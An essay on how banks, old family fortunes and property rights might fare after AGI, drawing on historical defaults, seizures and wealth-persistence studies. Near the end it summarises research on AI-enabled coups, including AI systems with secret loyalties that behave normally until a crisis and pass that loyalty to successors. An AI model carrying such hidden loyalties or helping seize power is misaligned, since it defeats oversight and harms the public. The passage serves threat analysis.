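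American banks' results do not show this effect yet. The gap between what banks earn on their assets and what they pay for funding was 3.39% in the third quarter, above the pre-pandemic average of 3.25%, according to Shah's *FDIC-Insured Banks' Q3 Earnings Grow Y/Y, Asset Quality Holds Steady*. Domestic deposits grew for the ninth quarter in a row, but mostly in accounts too large to be fully insured, the kind customers rushed to empty at Silicon Valley Bank.

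Customers may also make payments without banks by using stablecoins, which are digital tokens that their issuers promise to exchange for a dollar each. An AI agent could pay with them at any hour without a bank card. But a US law passed in July 2025 forbids issuers from paying interest to holders, which makes stablecoins less attractive for savings.

Technology companies have found it harder to replace banks as lenders. By mid-2020 the Chinese payments company Ant Group had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans, but it kept only about 2% of its lending on its own books. Banks and other investors supplied the rest. Chinese regulators stopped its stock market listing that November and later made it put more of its own money at risk. Apple also relies on a bank for its credit card. Technology companies might still take much of the banks' profit without replacing them. If one company's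 assistant chose the bank for millions of customers, the company could make banks bid for those customers.

Investment funds have taken more business from banks, but they borrow from banks to do it. Large US banks' lending to private equity funds, which buy whole companies, has reached $239 billion (Buttle, 2026, *Large US banks’ lending to private equity funds reaches $239bn*). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America account for 80% of the latest quarterly increase. Loans to financial firms other than banks grew more in the third quarter than any other kind of loan.

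Lending to a private credit fund is relatively safe for a bank because the fund's investors take the first losses. If a fund makes $100 of loans with $60 from its investors and $40 from a bank, the bank loses nothing unless the loans lose more than $60. But the bank has a harder time seeing its total exposure. For example, it may have lent to a data centre directly, to a fund that financed the centre, and to people whose jobs the centre's AI systems replaced.

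### What favours the banks

AI could also make banks cheaper to run. American banks' running costs were $163.9 billion in the third quarter, more than half of their revenue, and salaries and benefits make up a large part of those costs. If AI cut total running costs by a fifth, banks would save about $33 billion a quarter. Before extra tax, that saving would equal nearly two-fifths of their $84.8 billion profit. But costs are still rising, by 7.7% over the past year, and competition might force banks to pass any savings on to customers.

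Fees from AI companies add little to the banking industry's profit. If banks charged 0.5% to arrange the $305 billion of bonds that the hyperscalers are on course to sell this year, they would collect about $1.5 billion, less than 2% of the industry's profit in one quarter. A few investment banks would get most of it.

Banks' legal position is probably worth more. They have licences to take deposits, government insurance for those deposits and access to loans from the central bank. Two days after regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve offered banks loans of up to a year against the face value of their government bonds, so a bank could borrow $100 against a $100 bond with a market value of $73. The loans meant banks didn't have to sell bonds in a panic, but they had to pay market interest on the loans, so the losses remained.

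### Who controls a rescued bank

A bank that has lost its capital needs new shareholders, and in a general crisis the government may be the only willing buyer. Suppose a bank's shares are worth $10 billion and the government buys $40 billion of new shares at the same price. The government now owns 80% of the bank and can outvote the family that used to control it.

Something close to this happened in Britain. From 2008 the government put about £45 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland and ended up owning about 84% of the bank. The chief executive left, and ministers could press the bank to lend more at home and pay smaller bonuses. By the time the government sold its last shares in May 2025, it had got back about £10 billion less than it put in.

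The United States took much less control. In October 2008 the Treasury agreed to put $125 billion into nine of the largest banks, and it later invested in hundreds more. In return it received preferred shares, which paid 5% a year for five years and 9% after that but carried almost no voting rights. It also received warrants, which let it buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price, up to a total of 15% of its investment. Banks needed permission to raise their dividends and had to accept limits on executives' pay. The Treasury could appoint two directors only if a bank missed six quarterly dividends.

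Critics say these terms were far too generous to the banks' owners. Three weeks earlier, Warren Buffett had invested $5 billion in Goldman Sachs at 10% a year, twice the Treasury's rate, and received warrants to buy another $5 billion of shares. Veronesi and Zingales estimated in *Paulson's Gift* (2010) that the government's plan raised the value of investors' claims on the banks by about $130 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $21–44 billion. Most of the gain went to people who had lent to the banks, but shareholders kept their stakes in companies that might otherwise have failed, and benefited when share prices recovered.

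The Treasury invested about $205 billion in banks through this programme and got back more than $225 billion, as the programme's defenders point out. This answers the charge that taxpayers lost the money, but it doesn't show that they received a fair price for the risk. Executives also didn't have to give back what they had already earned. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers had together received about $2.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and the firms' collapse in 2008.

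A bank's owners can therefore keep control through a rescue if the government chooses not to take over. After AGI, governments would find it harder to remain so lenient. The American banks rescued in 2008 could buy out the Treasury because most of their borrowers still had jobs or found new ones. If wages never recovered, a bank whose borrowers relied on them would repeatedly need public money, and the government would have less reason to leave the old owners in charge.

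## Whether old fortunes would keep their share

A family can avoid the risks of owning a bank by spreading its money across many companies, bonds and land. This may keep it rich, but it will keep its share of the world's wealth only if its fortune grows as fast as the total. Some writers think AGI would make this easier than it has ever been, while others think newcomers would soon own most of the new economy.

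### Why existing fortunes might last

L Rudolf L argues that rich people now struggle to buy results. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and for most of its history Blue Origin had much more money, yet SpaceX left it far behind. Rich owners often can't tell which engineers are exceptional, few such engineers exist, and many of them care more about a project than about pay. L Rudolf L expects AI to remove all three obstacles, because a company could run as many copies of its best AI researcher as its chips allowed. A venture capital fund, which buys stakes in young companies, could start hundreds of AI-run companies without human founders, and people without money would lose their usual way of overtaking the rich.

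This argument is fairly convincing about outsiders, but it doesn't show that one rich family would gain on another. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that if everyone could use equally good AI investment advisers, all investors would earn about the same return, so each would keep roughly the same share of wealth. But AI company stock might rise enormously just before that happened. Today's AI founders and investors could then stay on top permanently, with the old banking families far below them.

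*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) describes a simple model in which patient investors, who spend the smallest share of their income, end up with nearly all wealth. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year. One spends half its income, so its fortune grows by 5% a year. The other spends a tenth, so its fortune grows by 9%. After fifty years the second family is about six and a half times as rich as the first. Once the most patient investors own almost everything, the shares hardly change.

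Christiano calls this model naive and accepts that it doesn't fit the past. People have been the most important resource, and investors could not own the next generation. Someone with 1% of all capital received only about 0.3% of the world's output, because most output went to wages. Governments taxed or confiscated that income. After an investor died, the heirs and managers of the fortune had other aims.

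Advanced AI could make it easier for old fortunes to keep their share. If wages fell to almost nothing, 1% of the capital would bring in about 1% of all income. An owner could also design a machine manager that shared his aims and never died. The argument is weakest on taxes. Christiano suggests that machines might win political representation, and that governments would then have no particular reason to redistribute wealth away from the aims of the machines' owners, but this is much more speculative than the rest. He finds the whole argument "plausible though very far from certain".

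Trammell and Patel think the rich might also earn higher returns than everyone else, partly because small investors can rarely buy shares in private companies. These companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. The usual explanation for the rise is that more of a company's value now comes from things like secret technology, which outsiders struggle to assess and which would lose value if the company published the details. A fund with $10 billion can pay experts to examine such a company, but someone with $1,000 can't. In a very unequal world, companies would also have less reason to list their shares, since ordinary savers would have little money to invest. AI could reverse the trend by making companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool, and Trammell and Patel leave open which effect would be larger.

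New companies currently interrupt the growth of old fortunes. When a young company takes customers from established ones, its founders and early employees get rich, and many of them didn't start out rich. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once machines, which people can own and leave to their children, replace human entrepreneurs.

Trammell and Patel don't expect the most cautious families to end up richest, however. Suppose an investment has a 60% chance of doubling and a 40% chance of becoming worthless. It gains 20% on average, but someone who puts all their money into such investments ten times in a row has only a 0.6% chance of having anything left. Someone who stakes a fifth of their wealth each time, as a formula called the Kelly rule recommends, typically grows about 2% richer per round and never loses everything. Trammell and Patel write that if everyone saves at the same rate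 and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly this way will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

An investor that goes bankrupt can miss most of the gains from a good investment. The crypto exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, but other losses bankrupted it later that year. Its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, when Anthropic was worth less than $20 billion. By the time Anthropic listed, it was worth about $1.5 trillion.

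### Why they might be diluted

Suppose a family's fortune grows by 20% a year in an economy where total wealth grows by 30%. After ten years the fortune is 6.2 times as large and total wealth is 13.8 times as large, so the family has kept 6.2/13.8, or about 45%, of its original share. In general, the part of its share that it keeps after T years is

[(1 + f)/(1 + g)]^T

where f is the growth rate of the fortune and g is the growth rate of all wealth. In each row of the table, the fortune grows two-thirds as fast as total wealth.

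| Growth of all wealth | Growth of the fortune | Share kept after 10 years | Share kept after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 91% | 75% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 74% | 40% |
| 30% | 20% | 45% | 9% |

A family that invests badly has decades to notice and change course at today's growth rates, but only a few years in an economy that grows by 30% a year. A fortune that grows as fast as the economy still keeps its share, so the two sides' main disagreement is over why old fortunes would grow more slowly.

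The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in his essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that old fortunes might not keep their share, partly because a technological revolution changes which assets are worth owning. Land was the main form of capital for most of history, until industrialists who had started with much less money built factories and overtook the landowners. Today's fortunes consist largely of company shares, buildings and bonds, but after AGI the best investments might be AI systems, computing power or something that doesn't exist yet.

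Owners of the old kind of capital also find it hard to charge newcomers the full amount that the capital is worth to the newcomers. Suppose a landlord knows that a field earns a farmer £100 a year beyond what the farmer needs to live on, so he can charge nearly £100 in rent. A factory on the same field would earn £1,000, but the landlord knows nothing about factories and has to compete with other landlords, so he charges the industrialist £120. The industrialist keeps £880 and uses it to build another factory.

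Millidge thinks old fortunes can't, in practice, protect their share by buying a small piece of everything, because an index fund holds companies that are already on the stock exchange, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from companies that are new or won't sell to outsiders. Many internet companies needed so little money that their founders never had to give up a large stake, but this is much less true of AI companies. Anthropic's founders own only about 10% of the company, largely because they had to raise so much money, and most of the rest belongs to investors and employees.

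Christiano had already considered the objection that some of the wealth investors create goes to other people. He replies that if other people keep receiving windfalls, then being in a position to receive them is another kind of capital, and a shrewd investor can own a share of it. His reply works only if every source of new wealth is for sale, which Millidge denies.

Millidge exaggerates when he says it is practically mathematically impossible for incumbents to keep control of a growing economy unless they capture all the value. Suppose that each time total wealth doubles, old fortunes grow by 99% instead of 100%. After ten doublings, total wealth is about a thousand times as large, but the old fortunes still have 95% of their original share. If they grew by only 50% at each doubling, they would have 6% of it. Small losses do little harm for a long time, so the size of the loss matters much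 more than whether there is one. Millidge guesses that incumbents now capture less than half of new value, but he offers no data.

The newcomers in his essay are AI systems that own property, and he compares their wealth with that of all humanity. The same reasoning applies to old and new human fortunes only while people without money can still start successful companies. If they can't, and the law doesn't let AI systems own anything, any share one old fortune loses goes to another old fortune or to the state.

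### What happened to Britain's landowners

Millidge's main historical example is the aristocracy, which owned most of the land and controlled the government when the Industrial Revolution began but lost its dominance within one or two centuries. Britain is a good place to test this because it industrialised first and no revolution or invading army took its landowners' property.

Titled landowners stayed rich despite competition from industry. Lindert (1986), in *Unequal English Wealth since 1670*, used probate records, which value what people owned when they died. Between 1740 and 1873, merchants and titled landowners gained wealth much faster than shopkeepers, craftsmen and small farmers did, even leaving aside the value of their land and buildings. Meanwhile, Piketty's estimates imply that farmland fell from more than half of Britain's capital in 1700 to less than a tenth by 1910. Millidge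 is therefore right that the old form of capital lost its importance, but many of its owners had coal under their fields, land in growing cities or money in railway shares. The Grosvenor family, for example, owned fields on the edge of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia.

Imported grain threatened landowners more directly. In 1846 Parliament voted to remove most of the tariffs protecting British farmers, and from the 1870s railways and steamships brought in cheap American wheat. Some landowners' farming incomes fell by half. Historians such as David Cannadine have long dated the aristocracy's economic decline from this period.

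Bond and Morton (2023), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, disagree. They found probate values for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in those years. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its price around the end of the nineteenth century, but the peers' average wealth rose after inflation and kept pace with average income. It fell only among peers who inherited their titles from about 1922. Bond and Morton infer that many peers had already moved money out of land. They also report that Rothery found no significant fall in wealth between 1870 and 1935 among 250 families of the landed gentry, the class just below the peers.

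These records probably understate the damage from cheap grain. Probate values left out land until 1894, and Bond and Morton exclude family settlements, legal arrangements that kept an estate together for the next heir, so much of the property that lost the most value is missing. Bond and Morton reply that settled land paid an income to the heir, who could add it to his personal wealth. Keeping pace with average income is also a lower standard than keeping a share of the total. Britain's population grew by about three-quarters between 1861 and 1911, so a fortune that only matched average income lost more than two-fifths of its share of the total.

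Death duties fit the timing of the later decline much better. The government charged the largest estates 8% from 1894, 20% by 1910, 40% from 1920 and as much as 80% after the Second World War. If heirs can't avoid the tax or rebuild the fortune, taxing it at two successive deaths leaves 36% of it at a 40% rate and 4% at an 80% rate. Peers who inherited after the 1920 increase left nearly £10 million less on average, in 2018 prices.

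Probate records may overstate this decline. Peers could give property to their children before dying or put it into trusts, and the records include neither. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier paper by Bond and Morton, cites an estimate by the economic historian Neil Cummins that hidden wealth accounts for 20–32% of the recorded decline among the richest Britons up to 1992.

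The same paper provides the best evidence that industrial rivals were not the main cause. Businessmen who became peers from the 1880s onwards were much richer than the old landed peers, but their families later lost more, until the gap disappeared. If industry had simply beaten land, the newer families should have stayed ahead. The paper dates the serious decline from the Second World War, later than Bond and Morton's 2023 study does, because the new peers' fortunes had hidden earlier losses among the old ones. By then, rich people in general were losing ground. The richest 1% owned about 70% of Britain's wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s. Rubinstein (2004), in *Loaded, landed and out of luck*, also attributes what happened to the rich in the twentieth century mainly to taxation.

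Democracy and war led to the taxes. Reforms in 1867 and 1884 gave the vote to most working men, and in 1911 Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to block budgets. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that governments taxed the rich heavily to compensate everyone else for their sacrifices in the world wars. Industrialisation contributed indirectly by bringing workers together in cities where they could organise. A state that no longer needed workers or soldiers might face less of this pressure.

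Most British peers stayed rich, but as a class they no longer govern Britain. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* puts their average wealth at more than £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century, and about £5 million later. Taylor's *Different class* (2025) reviews a book by Eleanor Doughty that describes a "slow metamorphosis" that softened their decline.

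The British landowners also had much more time to adapt than owners might have after AGI. At 2% growth a year, roughly Britain's rate in the nineteenth century, output takes a hundred years to grow sevenfold, while at 30% it takes less than eight years. A landowner could watch railways spread for twenty years before buying shares, but an owner who waited that long after AGI would miss nearly all the growth.

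### How long family fortunes last

Rich families often fail to preserve their fortunes, although doing so is easy in principle. The United States had about 4,000 millionaires in 1900. Victor Haghani and James White calculate in *The Missing Billionaires* (2023) that if a quarter of them had started with at least $5 million, invested it in the stock market and spent 2% of it a year, their descendants would now include almost 16,000 billionaires, even after taxes. Forbes counted only about 700 billionaires in the country when they were writing, and hardly any of those owed their money to a millionaire of 1900. The other rich families of 1900 had spent more, invested badly or both.

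Turnover on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans is also high. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu report in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015) that only 34 of the 400 people on the first list, in 1982, were still there in 2014. This figure exaggerates the losses, because many of the others had died and left their money to several heirs. But Kaplan and Rauh found in *Family, Education, and Sources of Wealth among the Richest Americans* (2013) that the proportion of the list who had grown up wealthy fell from 60% in 1982 to 32% in 2011.

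Most families that dropped off the list could have stayed on it without access to exclusive investments if they had held an ordinary index fund, spent little and not divided the money. The smallest fortune on the 1982 list was about $75 million, and in 2014 it took $1.55 billion to qualify. American shares returned roughly 12% a year over that period, including dividends, which would have turned $75 million into about $2.8 billion before taxes and spending.

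Studies that follow families over several generations find much more persistence. Clark and Cummins tracked people with rare surnames in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012* (2015) and estimated that the elasticity of wealth between generations is about 0.70 to 0.75. At 0.72, if a family has m times the average wealth, its children will typically have m^0.72 times the average. A family with 100 times the average would have 28 times the average after one generation, 11 after two, 5.6 after three and 3.4 after four.

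Those great-great-grandchildren are still comfortably richer than most people, which is why surnames reveal persistence after a century, but they have lost more than 96% of the family's original multiple. In *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run* (2021), Barone and Mocetti compared modern taxpayers in Florence with people of the same surname in 1427. Descending from a family near the top of the 1427 distribution, rather than one near the bottom, was associated with about 12% more wealth today. It is remarkable that any advantage lasted nearly six hundred years, but 12% more wealth is not enough to place someone in a ruling class.

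Families can also recover after losing their capital. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021), Ager, Boustan and Eriksson studied white Southerners who lost much of their wealth when the United States abolished slavery. By 1900 the slaveholders' sons had almost caught up with the sons of families that had been equally rich before the war but had owned fewer slaves. Marriages and connections to other elite families may have helped, while inherited skills seem to have mattered less.

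All of this evidence comes from economies in which people could earn a lot from work. Heirs who had lost their money could use their education and contacts to make more, and outsiders could become rich enough to overtake established families. Trammell and Patel expect neither route to wealth to matter much under full automation. An heir's wealth would then depend on how much the parents had, how much of it they passed on and how many children shared it.

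### What would decide it

If nearly all income went to owners, total wealth would grow at roughly the average return on capital multiplied by the fraction of their income that owners saved. If the return were 30% and owners saved 80% on average, total wealth would grow by 24% a year. A family that earned the same return but saved 95% would grow its fortune by 28.5% a year and increase its share of total wealth by 43% in ten years. If that family earned only 20% because it couldn't buy the best assets, its fortune would grow by 19% a year, and it would lose a third of its share in ten years despite saving more than the average owner.

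Being able to invest before a company goes public can matter a great deal. Private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, and it was worth about four times as much when the public could first buy its shares in November. But investors didn't need an old fortune to get in early. Anthropic's first large investors included Jaan Tallinn, who had helped build Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who had both made their fortunes in technology.

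Old families can invest in young companies through venture capital funds, which typically charge 2% of the money invested each year plus a fifth of the profits. These fees would reduce a 30% annual return to about 22%. Over ten years, an investor who paid them would end up with a little over half as much as one who earned the full 30%. Families that can invest directly or run their own fund would therefore have a large advantage over families that rely on outside funds.

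Heirs could still spend down a fortune that earns the full return. A trust can prevent this by paying descendants an income without letting them sell the assets. Trammell and Patel expect families to use trusts more, because an heir who spent the capital could never earn it back. Inheritance can also divide a fortune, and Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that if each heir has four children and splits the money equally among them, each grandchild gets a sixteenth of it. British peers avoided this by leaving most of the estate to the eldest son. A family trust could also keep the money together, but the trustees would then decide how to invest it and how to vote its shares, so the descendants would be wealthy but have little control.

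Whether newcomers can still get rich depends partly on how long the transition takes. L Rudolf L accepts that AI has so far made it easier to start a company, because a few people can now do work that used to need a large staff. But Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that AI makes it easier to extract value from information that other people produce, and that organisations with scale and capital will gain most. If an inventor publishes a good idea, for example, a large company's AI systems could develop a rival product before the inventor has hired anyone. The paper does not measure this effect.

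If people can found AI companies for another twenty years before machines take over that work too, many of the largest fortunes by then will belong to people who are not rich today. Old banking and industrial families would then be most at risk of losing their share of wealth before full automation. If the arguments of Christiano and of Trammell and Patel are right, whoever was richest when full automation arrived would keep their share afterwards, unless governments taxed the wealth away or AI systems began to own property themselves.

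## Who would enforce ownership

Forecasts in which today's fortunes last for centuries assume that somebody will keep enforcing the owners' claims. Suppose a family owns a data centre and the company renting it stops paying. The family takes its title deed and lease to court, and a judge orders the tenant to pay or leave. If the tenant ignores the order, bailiffs change the locks, backed by police in case the tenant's guards refuse to move. If the judge rejects the documents or the police refuse to act, the family has no practical control over the data centre, even though it holds the deed.

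Most financial wealth consists of records that somebody else keeps. An investor's shares are usually an entry in a broker's database, which must match an entry at a central depository. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The records still showed Russia as the owner, but the institutions that kept those records could no longer legally pay Russia.

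Some enforcement is already automated. Some American car lenders install a device that stops the engine from starting if the borrower misses payments. But a borrower can have a mechanic remove it, and then the lender needs a court again. A company that rents out AI systems is in a stronger position, because it can cut off a customer with one command. But its staff give that command, and if they ignored the shareholders, the shareholders would need a court and police, as the family with the data centre did.

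### What economic models assume

Kulveit criticises economists for taking the enforcement of property rights for granted in most of their models of AGI. He argues that enforcement requires a state that can overpower everyone else, can find out who has broken the rules and is willing to act as an independent referee. Communist and colonial governments took private property on a huge scale without AI. An economist who assumes that property will be secure after AGI is therefore also making an assumption about who will govern.

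Kulveit illustrates the danger of relying on many assumptions with a hypothetical forecast that depends on ten, each with a 60% chance of being right. If one mistake is enough to overturn the forecast, it holds in only 0.6^10, or 0.6%, of cases. The result is so low partly because the calculation treats the assumptions as independent. In practice many would hold or fail together, since a state that can protect property can probably also collect taxes and keep the electricity on.

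Kulveit doesn't object to narrow models with plainly stated assumptions, but he counts Trammell's work on capital among the writing that misleads people. His criticism is partly fair. Trammell and Patel's mathematics describes how fortunes would grow if their owners kept them, but it isn't evidence that they would. Kulveit's criticism doesn't show that owners would lose their fortunes, either. Past conflicts between rulers and financiers are more informative about whether owners would keep them.

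### Rulers who turned on financiers

Philip IV of France owed money to the Knights Templar, a religious military order that ran one of Europe's largest banking networks and looked after the French royal treasury. On 13 October 1307, his officers arrested Templars all over France, where the order had few of its fighting men. They tortured many into confessing to heresy, and in 1312 the pope dissolved the order. He gave its property to a rival order, the Hospitallers, who had to pay the French crown at least 200,000 livres before they could take possession.

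When Edward III of England fell far behind on his debts to the Bardi and Peruzzi banks of Florence, no court could make him pay. The banks had lent him money for his war against France, which began in 1337. The Peruzzi failed in 1343 and the Bardi in 1346. The Florentine chronicler Giovanni Villani wrote that Edward owed the two banks a total of about 1.5 million gold florins. The historian Edwin Hunt has argued that the true figure was much lower and that the banks had other serious losses, so Edward may not deserve all the blame for their failure.

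Modern owners have lost property in similar ways. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the oil company Yukos, was the richest man in Russia and was giving money to opposition parties. Armed agents arrested him on his plane at a Siberian airport that October. The government then sent Yukos tax bills of more than $20 billion and auctioned off its main oil-producing business, which the state oil company Rosneft soon acquired. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014, arbitrators in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders $50 billion. The shareholders had the records and the ruling, but Russia refused to pay, and they have spent years searching for Russian state property abroad that a foreign court would let them seize.

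China's treatment of Jack Ma, the founder of Ant Group, was milder. Regulators stopped Ant's listing in 2020, ten days after he criticised them in a speech. In 2023 he gave up control of the company, and his voting power fell from just over 50% to about 6%. He kept his shares and the cash-flow rights attached to them, and he is still a billionaire.

Neither government set out to abolish great fortunes. Forbes counted 17 Russian billionaires in 2003 and 87 in 2008, after Khodorkovsky had gone to prison. Most rich Russians kept their money by staying out of politics. A financial elite could survive AGI on the same terms, staying rich without being in charge.

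### Why rulers usually pay

Seizures become famous partly because they are unusual. A ruler who takes a lender's money can't borrow from that lender again, so paying is often the more profitable choice. Suppose a king owes a debt of D, being able to borrow again is worth b a year to him, and p is his chance of surviving each year on the throne. If defaulting would end his credit for good, he gains by paying when

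b × p/(1 − p) > D

The left side is the value he can expect from future credit. The table applies this to a debt of 100.

| Situation | p | b | Value of future credit | Better choice for the king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 95% | 10 | 190 | Pay |
| A war he may lose | 80% | 10 | 40 | Default |
| A new lender appears | 95% | 3 | 57 | Default |
| He hardly needs to borrow | 95% | 1 | 19 | Default |

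*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes both dangers in the middle rows. Medieval rulers mostly honoured their debts, but several repudiated them when a more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I of England seized the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale, and Philip IV moved against the Templars in similar circumstances. Rulers also tended to default during major wars, when they had little reason to care about their credit ten years later.

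England's early Stuart kings had such bad reputations that they had to force people to lend to them. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, then refused to return the money and demanded a renewal. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628.

After Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary in 1688, the crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Since Parliament represented people with property, lenders now had a veto over default. North and Weingast argue that the bargain lasted because both sides had reasons to keep it. Parliament had shown that it could remove a king, and in return for its veto it gave William enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France.

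Investors responded by lending far more. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest rates on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 6–8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% by the 1730s. The later decline was slow, and the economists Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh have argued that wars affected Britain's borrowing costs more than the new institutions did. But lenders would hardly have increased their loans so much if they had expected the crown to behave as James I had.

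Lending to a ruler who repeatedly defaults can still be profitable. Philip II of Spain stopped payments to his bankers four times. In *Serial defaults, serial profits*, Drelichman and Voth (2010) examined 435 of his short-term loan contracts from 1566 to 1600 and worked out month by month what each lender paid and received. Of the 60 families that put their own money at risk, five lost money and 51 earned more than the 7.14% they could have earned on the king's long-term bonds. The average return was about 15.5% a year.

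The lenders did well because they charged high interest in normal years and King Philip settled after each default. He agreed to repay an average of 62% of what he owed in 1577, and 80% in 1597. The Maluenda brothers lost money on a loan they made in 1595, but their family earned about 20.6% a year on all its lending. If Philip had paid nothing after the defaults of 1575 and 1596, 42 of the 60 families would still have made a profit.

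These returns are estimates. The contracts show what the king promised, but Drelichman and Voth had to reconstruct what he paid from the terms of the settlements. They chose assumptions that made lending look less profitable, so the main finding probably holds. However, their records begin after the defaults of 1557 and 1560, which affected an earlier group of German bankers.

Philip settled because he needed his bankers. He was at war almost every year of his reign, and they could deliver money to his armies in Flanders while he waited for silver from the Americas. Drelichman and Voth (2011), in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, argue that his Genoese bankers could stop lending as a group. A banker who lent to the king anyway risked being cheated, because the king might default on him to make peace with the others. In 1575 Philip exempted one family, the Fuggers, from the default, and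 they kept transferring money for him while he wasn't paying anyone else.

The bankers' protection would have been much weaker if Philip had not needed their loans (the last row of the table). A government that owned AI-run factories, or could tax them heavily, might not need loans. But it might borrow enormous sums to build the factories, as AI companies are doing now, and it would then have to treat its lenders well while construction continued.

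### Orders that people can refuse

A ruler who wants to seize property also needs people to do it, and they sometimes refuse. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the lawmakers out. They didn't do it, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law within three hours of its declaration.

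*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could remove a check on rulers. Even dictators now depend on supporters who run the state and put down revolts, and who can change sides. If AI systems did the office work, and drones and robots replaced soldiers and police, a ruler could manage without those supporters. The ruler could also save a copy of an AI system that had proved loyal and replace the systems in use with fresh copies to keep them loyal.

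Soldiers and police sometimes refuse orders, which has protected crowds better than it has protected tycoons. Soldiers may hesitate to shoot at people who could be their neighbours, but Russian agents had no trouble arresting an unpopular billionaire. Automated police would remove this protection, and in this respect a rich family would lose less than the public would.

The loss of human officers would matter more to owners if they ever had to remove a ruler, because an automated army would have no officers to desert him. James II had an army in 1688, but he fled after many of his officers, including John Churchill, went over to William. Parliament's threat to remove later kings was believable because people remembered this.

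After 1688, England's kings also lacked the staff to interfere with property on a large scale. North and Weingast note that the central administration that had enforced royal attempts to alter property rights was destroyed in 1641. Nobody rebuilt it, partly because many groups feared that even a small version would grow. AI could provide such an administration cheaply, and a government might introduce it for harmless reasons, such as processing tax returns, long before anyone used it to take property.

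### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three risk factors. One is that leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who are loyal to the law or at least have consciences, with AI systems loyal to the leaders personally. Officials might accept this gradually, because each replacement would save money or respond to a real threat.

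AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A developer might build a system that behaves normally for years but serves one person in a crisis, and the armed forces that bought it might not find out. If AI systems helped design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. If one project were well ahead, a few people could use AI systems that are better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons research. Coups have usually required many collaborators, any of whom could reveal the plan. A few people with the equivalent of millions of expert assistants would need far fewer collaborators.

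The report is an argument about what could happen, and no army today could operate without people. The argument also depends on the systems doing what the plotters wanted, which nobody can yet guarantee. But it doesn't require full automation of the economy, because a government could automate the relevant parts of its security forces while most people still had jobs.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, that outside experts check them for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control the most capable systems. If governments managed this, automated forces might protect property better than human ones, because a machine built to obey the law can't be bribed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could even enforce agreements between countries that neither side could break. A similar system could bind a government to respect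 property, as Parliament tried to do after 1688, but everyone else would have to trust that its builders had left no exception for themselves.

### Governments, AI companies or financiers

Governments have by far the strongest position today because they control the armies, police and courts. A data centre is hard to hide or move, and it depends on a power line. Its owners could do little if police came to seize it, and the engineers who run the AI systems have homes and families within reach of the law.

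A government may depend on a company for the technology its forces use, which is a weakness. In September 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet there. He refused, and Ukraine had no substitute. An army that relied on a company's AI to operate would depend on that company far more, particularly if it couldn't inspect the system or run it without the company's updates.

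MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider whether a company could build an automated army. They expect that robots could eventually build factories and more robots with little human help, and that industrial output could then double every few years or even every few months. At that rate, a company with a modest lead could soon have more machines than a state. But such large factories would be visible from space, so the company could succeed only if the government did not intervene during construction. A company would probably find it easier to gain influence over forces the state had already paid for.

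Financiers have the least direct access to force. They own claims on AI companies and lend to governments, but they don't operate the systems or hold a majority of the votes at the leading developers. Ukraine's request went to Musk, and SpaceX's other investors had no part in the decision.

Shareholders have controlled an army before. The East India Company, which belonged to private investors in London, conquered much of India and had more than 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century. But the British government considered the company's profits and wars too important to leave to shareholders. Parliament put its political decisions under a government board in 1784. After a large part of the company's Indian army rebelled in 1857, the state took over its territories and soldiers. The shareholders still received dividends until 1874, so they too kept an income after losing control.

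### Whether owners could hold on to their position

Some people who work in AI say that they need to get rich now, before everyone else falls into a "permanent underclass". Critics reply that capitalists would have no clear way to stabilise such a society, because they would need an armed force to protect them from the underclass, and whoever controlled that force would not need to share power with them.

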